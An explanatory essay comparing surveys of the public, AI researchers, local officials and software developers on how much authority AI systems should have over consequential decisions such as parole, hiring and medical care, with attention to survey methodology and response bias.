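# What AI researchers, officials and the public think machines should be allowed to decide

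## What the surveys measure and whom they ask

Machine autonomy is how much of a decision an AI system makes and carries out without a person approving it. Pollsters and academics have asked people about AI for more than a decade. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. The sharpest disagreements are about consequential decisions, those that seriously affect someone's liberty, health, income, opportunities or life, such as parole, hiring, loans, medical treatment and the use of lethal force.

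AI researchers, officials and the public all have a stake in what machines are allowed to decide. AI researchers publish on AI systems or build them. Officials hold public office or exercise public authority, and they range from town councillors to judges and military officers. The public is everyone, including the first two groups, and the adults in a survey of the public are meant to represent a whole population, whatever they know about AI. The three groups' answers are hard to compare because surveys differ in what they measure and in how they find respondents.

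### One decision, four levels of human control

Take a prisoner who has become eligible for release. Someone has to weigh the criminal record, the behaviour in prison and whatever else is in the file. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, put this decision and six others to Swiss adults in 2022 and again in 2023, and offered four ways of making it:

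1. *Human only.* The parole board reads the file and decides. No AI system has any part in it.
2. *AI-assisted human decision.* A system also goes through the file and advises the board on what the best decision might be. The board decides, and may ignore the advice.
3. *AI decision with human oversight.* The system itself decides whether the prisoner goes free. A person checks each decision and steps in where necessary.
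4. *AI only.* The system decides, and nobody checks.

Each step down this list gives the machine more autonomy. The step from AI assistance to human oversight is the easiest to miss, because in both cases a person and a machine look at the same file and will often agree. If the board does nothing under AI assistance, no decision is made, but under human oversight the machine's decision stands. An official who has one afternoon for two hundred cases and approves them all without checking has in practice moved to AI only, even if the rules still require a human check.

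Baumann and colleagues find the two middle answers similar enough to merge in one of their main charts, under the label "human-AI collaboration". This is a fair way to save space, but a reader who sees only the merged figure can't tell who people want to have the last word, which is what matters most to a prisoner.

The scale describes who decides, not how good the software is. An excellent system can be limited to giving advice, for example, while a bad one runs unattended. People will have some system in mind when they answer, so the Swiss team first told them to picture the kind of software already in use, which learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions, and not the machines in the Terminator films.

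### Five attitudes that pass for one

People who write about these surveys often say that the public "accepts" or "rejects" AI in some field. This can refer to at least five different views, and a person can easily hold one without the others.

Baumann and colleagues asked the same people how best to make each of seven decisions and how acceptable it would be, on a five-point scale, for an AI system to make it. In 2023, across all seven decisions, 52% of answers about acceptability fell on the unacceptable side, but only 26% of answers about the best way to decide were "human only". The two results are compatible because many people who don't want a machine to decide are happy for it to advise. Reading the 52% as the share who want AI kept out altogether would overstate that share by a factor of two.

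Trust is a belief about the system, roughly that it will get things right and treat people fairly. It may lead to acceptance, but Baumann and colleagues treat the two separately. In the parole case, someone might believe that software predicts reoffending better than any board and still think the prisoner is owed a human decision. Someone else might think the software is mediocre but accept it because the boards are worse. Good evidence of accuracy should sway a person who objects out of distrust, but not one who thinks the decision isn't a machine's to make.

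Surveys also measure whether people would use a technology themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2021) surveyed 690 local officials in the United States in October 2020 for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* and found much more support for autonomous vehicles as public policy than willingness to ride in one. Research on technology adoption often defines acceptance as the willingness to use, buy or try something, which works well enough for cars but badly for parole. Prisoners don't choose the system, and most people who answer a survey don't expect to be prisoners, so they answer as citizens about what the state may do to somebody else.

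Expecting a development is also different from wanting it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked local politicians whether AI would increase or decrease various things between 2025 and 2050, and 83% expected more surveillance. That answer is clearly a prediction, but answers to vaguer items ("AI will have a positive impact") are easily mistaken for support. The problem is worst in surveys of AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, complain that most earlier surveys asked researchers for predictions, as if they had privileged access to the future. Partly as a result, there is more evidence on when researchers think machines will be able to do something than on whether they think machines should be allowed to.

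Finally, people may want a use regulated. Hatz and colleagues asked whether stricter requirements for AI in judicial decisions would benefit the United States. An official who agrees might want parole software removed, or might be content with it as long as somebody audits it. The answer doesn't place anyone on the four-level scale, because respondents at every level except perhaps "human only" have an obvious reason to say yes.

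How much experts and the public disagree about AI can depend on the kind of question they are asked. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) put several kinds of question to both groups in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a study for Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The experts were far more positive than the public about the expected effects of AI, but the two groups gave similar answers about whether the government would regulate it too little.

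There is also much more evidence on what people think of a use of AI than on how they behave when they encounter it. In the database behind Dreksler and colleagues' review, 88% of the questions put to the public concern what people know or think about AI, 4% what they feel, and 7% what they do or would do.

### How pollsters find each group

The best samples of the public are drawn from lists of addresses. Pew Research Center mails letters to random households on the US Postal Service's delivery file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult with the next birthday to join a standing panel. Nearly everyone therefore has a known chance of selection, which makes the panel a probability sample. In August 2024 Pew invited 5,961 panel members to answer questions on AI, and 5,410 did, a response rate of 91%. The rate is 3% when it also accounts for people who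 ignored the original letter or have since left the panel.

Quota panels are a common alternative. The company that worked for Baumann and colleagues admitted people until it had the right numbers by age, gender and language region. It then weighted the answers, counting some people for more and others for less, so that the sample also matched Switzerland on education and political orientation. In the 2022 round, 2,318 people began the questionnaire, 566 gave up, and 238 failed an attention check that told them to tick red and green as their favourite colours, whatever they really liked, which left 1,514. A sample like this can match the country on everything the company counts and still differ in other ways, such as how comfortable people are with computers, which could affect their answers about AI.

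Of the 112 studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples and 39% used quotas or weights. The remaining 43% recruited people online without probability sampling, quotas or weights.

No register of AI researchers exists, so survey teams collect the names of people who have written papers or spoken at conferences, look for their email addresses and invite them to take part. Pew did this for 21 conferences, found 7,933 addresses and got 1,013 responses, about one in eight. The first invitations produced so few replies that Pew stopped, waited for the academic year to begin, and tested whether a $25 gift card would help. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, invited 99,516 recent preprint authors and paid them nothing. Their stated response rate of 7.6% is the share who started the questionnaire. About 5.3% finished it, and the final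 analysis includes 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

The two teams also surveyed different kinds of people. Pew's list includes business events and conferences on ethics and government, so its "AI experts" are a broader group than AI researchers in the strict sense. The London sample is mostly academic, with 77% in universities or research organisations, but it also includes social scientists who study AI and people from other sciences who only apply it.

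Officials are easier to sample in one respect, because their names are public. CivicPulse, an American non-profit that surveys people in local government, keeps a list of elected officials in places with more than 1,000 residents and emails a random sample of them. It supplied the samples for Hatz and colleagues and for Horowitz and Kahn. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2025), which also surveyed school board members, received 1,399 responses in three weeks of recruitment.

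Krause, Fatemi and colleagues, in *What is the future of survey-based data collection for local government research?*, reviewed 176 surveys of city and county officials in 27 countries and found that response rates were falling, fastest for online surveys. When they emailed staff in 2,049 American city governments in late 2021, the response rate was slightly over 13% after an invitation and three reminders. Surveys of local officials are also limited by whom they contact. CivicPulse's municipal and county list includes mayors, county executives and council members, but hardly anyone who decides whether a prisoner goes free. Judges and parole boards make those decisions, so they need a separate survey.

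### What silence does to a comparison

A low response rate is not in itself an error. It does harm when the people who answer differ from the people who don't, on the very thing the survey is about. If a share $p$ of those invited reply, and $R$ and $N$ are the percentages who accept some use among those who reply and those who stay silent, then the survey is off by

$$(1-p)(R-N).$$

Suppose 5% of the people invited to a survey reply, and 60% of them accept parole software, compared with 50% of those who don't reply. The true figure is 50.5%, so the survey overestimates acceptance by 9.5 percentage points. When response rates are this low, almost the entire difference between respondents and non-respondents becomes error in the survey's result. A 5% response rate causes no bias if the two groups have the same views, but nobody can check whether they do, because the non-respondents' answers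 are missing.

Weighting can partly correct for who responds to a survey of the public, because a census shows what share of the population is older or has a degree. There is no census of AI researchers, so Pew left its experts' answers unweighted and warned that they represent only the experts who responded. Among those experts, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the United States, and the overall figure was 56%. Had equal numbers of men and women replied, the same opinions would have produced about 50%. The true mix of men and women in the field is unknown, and Pew's margin of error for the experts, about three points either way, accounts for chance in sampling but not for an unrepresentative mix. For their survey of officials, Hatz and colleagues had weights based on the population, education and voting record of each official's area, but used them only in their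 statistical models and left their headline percentages unweighted.

Some comparisons are still possible, because nonresponse is less likely to explain a large gap than a small one. If the researchers who didn't respond had been counted, a five-point gap between researchers and the public could easily have disappeared. For a forty-point gap to disappear, they would have to differ from the researchers who did respond by more than forty points, which is possible but would be surprising.

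### When a difference counts as measured

A difference between two groups counts as measured only if both answered the same question, at about the same time, in the same country. Otherwise it is suggestive, because differences in the question, timing or country may explain it.

The wording has to match across surveys because small differences in it change the answers. In *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) point to differences in terminology and in whether a question about automation covers the next five years or a lifetime. The answer options have to match too. Hatz and colleagues let officials say "I don't know" about AI's effects on their own communities but not about policies, and without that option, undecided respondents have to give a different answer.

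The timing of a survey matters because opinion on AI changes quickly. In the Swiss survey, the share of "human only" answers rose from 18% to 26% in the seventeen months around the release of ChatGPT. A pollster who surveyed researchers at the start of that period and the public at the end could have found an eight-point gap even if the two groups agreed at any given time.

Pew Research Center surveyed only experts living in the United States to make them more comparable with the American public, according to the *Q&A* on its study. O'Donovan and colleagues compared a 2024 survey of researchers from all over the world with 2023 surveys of the British public that shared some of the same questions. They warn that the comparisons "should not be read too precisely". When they checked whether their British researchers stood out on any major issue, they found no substantial divergence, which makes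 the difference in country less of a concern but doesn't address the difference in year.

Few surveys meet all three conditions, and those that come close are often about something else. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, but the questions were about whether AI systems could have experiences, not what they should be allowed to decide.

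Surveys leave out officials more often than researchers or the public. Hatz and colleagues knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers on AI, by Horowitz and Kahn, and almost no survey covers all three groups. Comparing them usually means combining separate studies that asked different questions. In 2022 and 2023, for example, local politicians were asked whether rules for courtroom software would benefit the country, while in 2024 the public and experts were asked whether AI would benefit them personally. Differences in the percentages may reflect the different questions rather than disagreement between the groups.

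## What the public accepts

Most Americans don't want AI to make important decisions on its own. Many would accept its help, as long as a person makes the final decision and is accountable for it.

People who want a human to make the final decision can still think highly of the software. A parole board can follow a system's advice when it is right and overrule it when the system has missed something, such as an illness that has left the prisoner unable to hurt anyone. If a release goes badly, the victims and the voters know whom to hold responsible. Keeping the board in charge takes some of its time, but it preserves most of the software's benefits and guards against its mistakes.

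Americans agree much more about who should have the last word, though, than about whether AI should help at all.

### Jobs, loans, college places, parole and medical priority

For the National AI Opinion Monitor, Rutgers University researchers asked 5,154 American adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026, about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call on these without human supervision. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI at all. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist without making the final call, and for parole 26% would.

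Only a minority of the public thinks AI should advise on hiring and parole while a person decides. Even if everyone who didn't ask for a ban is counted as open to some use of AI, the public splits roughly in half. The share of "human only" answers in Switzerland in 2023 was much lower, but the two surveys differ too much to compare directly.

The Rutgers researchers used a weighted online quota sample, not a probability sample, but a survey of a randomly recruited panel gave similar figures for a comparable decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults from Pew Research Center's panel about eight healthcare tasks. One was deciding health insurance claims, which resembles a loan decision because an institution grants or refuses someone money. Only 5% were open to AI deciding claims by itself, and 46% wanted AI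 to have no part in it.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the caution very well either. In the Rutgers survey, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. Among all respondents, 59% supported strict regulation, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favored strict regulation, even though the parties have swapped places since 2024 on which is more confident in AI.

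### Medicine, with a doctor in charge

People are more open to AI in healthcare, but how open depends heavily on the task. Yam and colleagues asked people to choose between AI alone, AI with a final human review, and no AI. For translating what a patient says, 26% chose AI alone, 52% wanted the human review and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more were open to AI analysing scans or explaining lab results if a human reviewed its work. Support was lower for diagnoses and lowest for insurance claims.

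*Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,000 adults about AI tools that make diagnosis and treatment decisions. Over half were comfortable with such tools, but only if a clinician could review and override the decision. This is AI decision with human oversight on the four-level scale, which gives the machine more authority than anything the Rutgers respondents supported in large numbers. When Yam and colleagues asked people about AI in their own care, for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable and 30% were comfortable. Gallup explicitly promised a doctor's veto in its question, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

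Gallup also asked over 1,000 primary care doctors to guess what patients would accept. Only about a third thought patients would be comfortable with AI making clinical decisions, roughly 20 points below the share of patients who were, according to 葉 (2026), *蓋洛普最新民調*, a Taiwanese news report on the poll. But patients' trust in AI to choose drugs or read medical images dropped sharply if no doctor checked its work.

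Some governments are already going further than this. In October 2026 Utah approved a trial in which AI can issue some prescriptions with no clinician reviewing them, as 葉 also reported. A few months earlier, Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) found that 62.9% of 1,000 adults surveyed would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. A repeat prescription for a stable patient is an easier case than a change of dose, so people might accept the Utah trial if someone explained it to them. But the trial removes the doctor's check, the condition that won over Gallup's respondents.

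### Doing the work and having the last word

A person can hand over nearly all of a task and still keep full authority over it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* with AI agents, programs that can carry out multi-step tasks for a user. They described 45 uses in nine areas of life, from booking a trip to getting support in emotional distress, and showed each of 289 American AI users one randomly chosen use from each area. For each use, they asked how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

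Of the answers, 15% were "the entire amount", 16% were "none", and the rest were somewhere in between. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95. Mental health had the lowest average, 1.51, and almost a third of respondents wanted no AI at all in that area.

People who wanted at least some AI then described in their own words how it should do the task. About two thirds of the usable replies asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to do the job itself, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted the agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The agent would do almost all the work in this case, but the person would keep full authority over the decision. A survey that asks only how much people want to automate will miss who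 they want to make the decisions.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do a lot of the work while they keep oversight or final authority. That seems right, but the direct evidence about authority is limited, because only 8.8% of the replies explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override. Many of the others may have taken that right for granted, since an agent that books your holiday works for you. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts, with 62% holding a positive view of AI, and the team recruited some participants through its own professional and personal networks.

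Unlike parole decisions, these are also mostly tasks that people delegate on their own behalf and can take back. As one would therefore expect, people are more careful about parole than about travel.

*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people would let AI fill whole social roles, using data on 30,994 people in 35 countries. People were most willing to accept AI as a companion, followed by mental-health adviser, teacher of children and doctor. This may be partly because they are reluctant to give AI authority. People can ignore a companion's suggestions, but teachers have power over children, and doctors control access to drugs and operations. The order could equally reflect how much harm a mistake could do, and a ranking of four roles can't distinguish between the two explanations.

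The two studies seem to disagree. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were more willing to delegate medical tasks than mental-health tasks, while respondents in the 35-country study were more willing to accept AI as an adviser than as a doctor. This may be because they had different roles for AI in mind. One of the medical tasks in the American study was suggesting a diagnosis from someone's symptoms, which AI could do without replacing the doctor, whereas the 35-country study asked about AI as the doctor.

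### Why people want a person to decide

The simplest reason people distrust AI is that it makes mistakes. Two thirds of Americans didn't trust AI to be safe in 2025, according to Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling of over 10,000 people. Asked to explain in their own words, they mainly mentioned inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults about generative AI, which produces text and images. Only 22% agreed that it can make the right decisions without human supervision, and only 20% that it can tell right from wrong.

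Trust varies with what the AI has to do. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American adult citizens around the start of April 2026. While 47% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to provide accurate information, only 32% trusted it that much to make unbiased decisions and 23% to make ethical ones. YouGov also asked how AI compares with people who do various things professionally, now and in ten years. Each respondent saw 15 of 22 abilities, and these five show the range:

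| Ability | AI is better now | About equal now | AI is worse now | AI will be worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 21% | 38% | 34% |
| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 20% | 50% | 42% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 10% | 57% | 52% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 12% | 58% | 56% |

Most people think AI is worse than a judge, which gives them a simple reason to prefer the judge. They also don't expect much to change in the next decade.

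Doubts about AI's ability don't seem to fully explain the public's reluctance to let it act alone. In diagnosis, 43% think AI is at least as good as the professionals, about twice the share who think so of court cases, yet Yam and colleagues found little support for AI making diagnoses on its own. Apparently many people who think AI could match a doctor still want a doctor to check it. Their reason may be practical rather than a matter of principle, since two equally good doctors will make different mistakes and a second opinion is useful even from an equal.

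Another reason is that people want to be treated as individuals. Wheeler and colleagues review earlier research which found that people resist medical AI partly because they fear it will neglect what is unique about them. A doctor who knows the patient can make an exception, and people doubt that an AI system would. In Pew's 2026 survey, 47% thought AI would worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% thought it would improve it.

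People also worry about discrimination, which is a related but separate problem, because a system could study each applicant closely and still favour men. Three quarters of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI in financial services could lead to bias or unfair treatment, according to Consumer Reports' *AI in Financial Services 2025 Report* (2026). When The Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition, polled adults on jobs, loans and housing, 75% supported making companies prove that their AI systems don't discriminate by race, gender or disability. The exact figure isn't very reliable, because an advocacy group has an interest in that answer and few people will defend discrimination in a survey.

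People also want someone to answer for the decision. According to 葉, nearly half of Gallup's respondents said that a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable with medical AI, and this mattered more to them than privacy, safety or cost. About 65% of the Americans Eom and colleagues surveyed agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, and 11% disagreed. This seems to conflict with wanting a person to answer for those decisions. But the statement didn't mention the company that built the system or the official who used it, so many people who agreed may have meant only that someone should be held responsible when AI does harm. Since 42% of the same sample thought that these systems can only do what humans tell them to do, I wouldn't read the 65% as a considered view about the moral responsibility of software.

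Disclosure may be so popular because people can't hold anyone to account for a decision they don't know AI made. In the Rutgers survey, 76% said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, 76% said the same of companies that use it to make decisions about customers, and 77% said the same of schools that use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. In a Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, nearly half of adults weren't sure whether AI had already played a part in their healthcare, and 53% felt they had little or no say over whether a provider uses it.

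Finally, people fear losing control of AI. About eight in ten US adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on a poll by AP-NORC, the news agency's joint research centre with the University of Chicago. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, talked about self-driving trucks taking his job and about the robots in "Terminator". The result doesn't show that eight in ten want humans to make parole decisions, because a person could want firm control over powerful AI and still be happy for a simple program to approve car loans.

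In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results, said Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Keeping a human in charge is a good safeguard against faulty machines, but it does little to stop people who want to misuse them.

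### The people who would let AI decide

Few people would give AI the last word, and some groups are more willing than others. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that men were more willing than women to delegate all four roles, with the widest gaps in medicine and education. The strongest predictor of willingness was trust in online information, ahead of optimism and satisfaction with life. In the United States, Yam and colleagues found that people with more education and higher incomes were more open to AI in all eight healthcare tasks. For prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI, with or without human review, compared with 59% of lower-income adults.

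Civiqs found that frequent users are much more positive about AI than other people, although they are a fairly small group. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) describes the same split. Kyle Dropp of Morning Consult, which ran the survey, added that Americans already use AI for decisions about health, money and the law, but that their trust lags behind their use.

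How much people want to automate may depend more on how they judge the task than on what type of person they are. When Wheeler and colleagues considered many factors together, people's general attitude to AI, politics and income had no statistically clear link to how much they wanted to automate. Trust in the AI agent for the particular task had a strong link, and each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation where they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. The same person may therefore readily let a machine book travel but refuse to discuss a divorce with one.

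Whether a majority accepts AI depends on what it would be allowed to do. Among Asian Americans, 65% were open to AI playing some role in health insurance claims, which includes AI with human review, compared with 45% of Hispanic, 40% of White and 39% of Black adults. Only 26% of Americans accepted AI acting alone even for translation. Views may differ in other countries. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that willingness to delegate varied by nearly 30 percentage points between countries, even after they adjusted for trust, optimism and other personal factors, and a gap that large can turn a minority in one country into a majority in another.

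There is less direct evidence on why these people prefer machines, but one plausible motive is distrust of the humans who decide now. An applicant who expects a loan officer to judge her by her accent has a good reason to prefer software that has no information about it, as long as the software hasn't learned the same prejudice from old loan records. YouGov found that more people trusted AI to be unbiased than to be ethical, which fits this motive but doesn't prove it. However, when Consumer Reports asked whether AI would increase or reduce bias in financial services, the largest group, 39%, weren't sure.

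The permissive minority can also point out that the human check the majority wants is only useful if the human catches mistakes. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's recommendations without making the joint decisions more accurate, particularly when people followed bad advice. A parole board can take the blame for following bad advice, but its review doesn't protect the prisoner from that advice.

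## What AI researchers accept, and how far they are from the public

AI researchers expect much more good from AI than the public does, but they don't necessarily want to put machines in charge. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked AI experts and members of the German public to rate futures in which AI runs companies or conducts international diplomacy. Both groups disliked these futures. They disagree more about how useful AI will be.

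Surveys have rarely asked researchers to choose among the four levels of human control, so most of the evidence on what they accept is indirect. It consists mainly of their hopes, their worries and their ratings of imagined futures. Software developers have answered more direct questions about authority, but their work differs from that of AI researchers.

### The researchers' case

In the University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. The researchers were especially hopeful about education and work. Among Pew's experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years.

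Few AI researchers argue that AI is harmless. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their answers about risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 21% were simply positive. So about two in three of the scientists who saw large benefits also saw large risks.

When asked what one thing worried them most, the researchers in the London survey mostly wrote about what people would do with AI. About 11% named deliberate harm by criminals or others, 10% named incorrect or inappropriate use, 9% misinformation and 7% the loss of jobs. One researcher did not fear a rogue superintelligence but worried about how people would use AI that was far more "stupid" for their own benefit. Only 4% named alignment and control (getting AI systems to act on human values and keeping them under human control),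 and 3% named threats to humanity's existence.

Someone who thinks this way has less reason than the public to care who makes the final decision, since human approval does little to stop people who misuse AI. Some researchers also worried about how well the public understands the technology (5%) and about hype (5%), so some probably think people fear the wrong things.

But the question allowed only one worry, so a researcher who named fraud may still firmly oppose AI judges, and the 3% can't be read as the share who take extinction seriously. One respondent did raise the issue of authority, and worried most about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing that it shares our interests. The researchers answered in June and July 2024, when AI systems could do much less by themselves than they can now.

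Many researchers also want their field to be more cautious than the public might expect. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In it, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work.

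### Disagreements within the field

The people who work on AI disagree with each other almost as much as they disagree with the public. Among the experts Pew Research Center surveyed, 53% of the men and 30% of the women were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. The men were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally, at 81% compared with 64% of the women.

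Women in the field may be less optimistic because they are less confident that the people who build AI consider women's perspectives. Three quarters of the experts thought AI designers take men's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, and 44% said the same about women's perspectives. Pew didn't test whether this explains the difference in optimism. In the London survey, almost all researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, and women agreed more strongly than men.

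Experts' confidence in companies also varied by employer. Six in ten of Pew's experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. The two groups had similar confidence in the government. The gap over companies may reflect self-interest, but it may also be because people inside a company see safeguards that outsiders don't. Even so, one expert at a private company told Pew's interviewers that responsibility isn't a major factor when companies choose what to work on and how fast to release it.

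### Futures in which AI makes the decisions

Letting AI complete a task is different from letting it govern a society. Driving is life-critical, and a driverless car with nobody watching is "AI only" on the four-level scale. Someone can accept such a car and still reject rule by machine, because people still set the goal and the rules. The passenger chooses where to go, a legislature decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the machine works out how to get there.

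Parole is harder to classify as either a task or governing. Releasing one prisoner looks like a task, and a legislature could set the goal in advance. But parole law leaves a good deal to judgement, such as how much risk to the public is acceptable for the sake of a prisoner's freedom. A system that decided every case in the country would settle that question in practice, and so would be doing some of the governing. The distinction is useful for cars and parliaments, but less so for most of the consequential decisions in between.

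Brauner and colleagues provide some evidence that experts draw a similar line. They wrote 71 short scenarios about things AI might do or cause within ten years, and showed each participant 15 of them at random. Participants rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it would be if it came true, which the researchers call its value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

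The public sample was 1,100 adults from a German research panel, recruited to resemble the population in age, gender, social status and region. The researchers recruited the 119 experts through their academic networks and from public lists of authors and conference speakers, and encouraged people to pass the invitation on. Most of the experts worked in Germany. Half had no more than five years' experience with AI, and 11 reported only basic knowledge.

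In these six scenarios AI has control over something important:

| In ten years, AI ... | Risk: experts / public | Benefit: experts / public | Value: experts / public |
|---|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11 / +36 | +55 / +22 | +50 / +4 |
| controls what and how we learn | +26 / +38 | +18 / +4 | −12 / −17 |
| holds leadership positions at work | +45 / +41 | +10 / −6 | −17 / −30 |
| runs companies | +25 / +49 | −10 / −17 | −22 / −34 |
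| conducts international diplomacy | +26 / +50 | −8 / −20 | −29 / −33 |
| decides about our death | +24 / +51 | −25 / −43 | −58 / −51 |

The experts were enthusiastic about self-driving cars, while the public was almost neutral, and their ratings of the cars' value differed by 46 points. The experts' average was negative in all five other scenarios, where AI has power over people or institutions. In those scenarios, they were at most 13 points more favourable than the public, and on decisions about death they were 7 points less favourable.

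These averages are rough because each person rated only 15 scenarios. About 25 experts rated a typical scenario, so the margin of error for their average is about 24 points either way. The difference over cars is much too large to be due to chance, but the three-point difference over diplomacy could easily have been ten points in either direction with another 25 experts. It is fairly certain that the experts dislike AI diplomats, but their mild dislike of AI that controls education could be due to chance.

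People may also have interpreted a scenario about death differently, with some picturing a hospital and others a battlefield. Separate questions are needed to learn what researchers think about weapons.

The table also doesn't show what experts think about courts. Brauner and colleagues list legal cases and political decision-making among the points of tension between experts and the public, and medical diagnosis among the points on which the two groups largely agree. Legal cases are the closest of these to parole. Similar views on companies and diplomacy therefore don't mean that experts and the public feel the same about every use of authority.

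### Where software developers draw the line

Unlike AI researchers, most software developers use AI to build other things and needn't know much about how it works inside, but they see its mistakes every day. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft which parts of their own work they would hand over to AI, a question that surveys of researchers seldom cover.

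The team asked each developer where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they didn't want it to handle. They divided the answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks and placed each on a five-level scale, according to the most autonomy the developer would tolerate:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
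3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only when the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto it.
5. AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Levels 2 and 3 both count as AI-assisted human decisions on the four-level scale, because nothing happens unless the developer acts. Level 4 counts as an AI decision with human oversight, because the machine's decision stands by default. Level 5 is AI only.

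In 74% of responses, the developers went no further than level 3. They accepted level 4 in 10% and level 5 in 16%. So when developers were willing to give up approval, they were usually willing to give up a veto too, perhaps because the tasks they had in mind were too routine to be worth watching.

The level developers accepted depended heavily on the type of task. For coding, testing and infrastructure, the typical answer was level 3. Developers were most permissive about testing, code review and security, where the odds of accepting a higher level were 67% greater than for development work such as coding. Much of this work is checking, so a machine's mistake is more likely to be noticed. Many developers saw AI as an extra safeguard against bugs, and one was happy to let it take over code review as long as a person reviewed the work afterwards.

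Developers were much more protective of design and planning, where a bad decision can derail a whole project, and of mentoring, learning and communication. The typical limit for both groups of tasks was level 2. Compared with development work, the odds of accepting a higher level were 58% lower for design and planning and 67% lower for the group that includes mentoring. "Mentoring and onboarding shouldn't be done by an AI", one developer wrote, and another said that relationships are important. These objections have little to do with accuracy, so a better model wouldn't resolve them.

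Choudhuri and colleagues also compared how developers felt about each task with how much autonomy they accepted for it. Developers kept more control over work they identified with and enjoyed. One wanted to keep writing code for the challenge. Parole board members may be just as attached to their work, but prisoners have no reason to care whether they enjoy it. An official's wish to keep making a decision is weaker evidence about who should make it than a citizen's wish to be judged by a person.

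Developers who felt more responsible for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they had to approve it. One explained that "marking my approval puts my name on it". But feeling more responsible had no clear effect on their willingness to move from required approval to an optional veto.

Mental effort did affect that step, but in the other direction, with developers more willing to let AI make the decisions when a task was more demanding. This is understandable in someone with too much to do, but it would be worrying if officials did the same, because the cases that take the most effort often most need a person's judgement.

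All these effects are modest. Together with the type of task, experience and attitudes to risk, they account for about 7% of the variation in the autonomy developers accepted. The figure rises to 49% when the model also includes each developer's general tendency to be more or less permissive, so developers evidently differ in some lasting way that the questionnaire didn't capture. Developers with more AI experience or more tolerance of risk tended to accept more autonomy, while years of building software made no clear difference.

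Two features of the study could have pushed the results towards caution. In the questionnaire, the team invited every developer to name something AI shouldn't handle, then treated any objection as a limit on what that developer would accept. When an answer fell between two levels, the headline figures used the lower one. But Microsoft sells AI and encourages its staff to use it, so its developers are probably more permissive than most.

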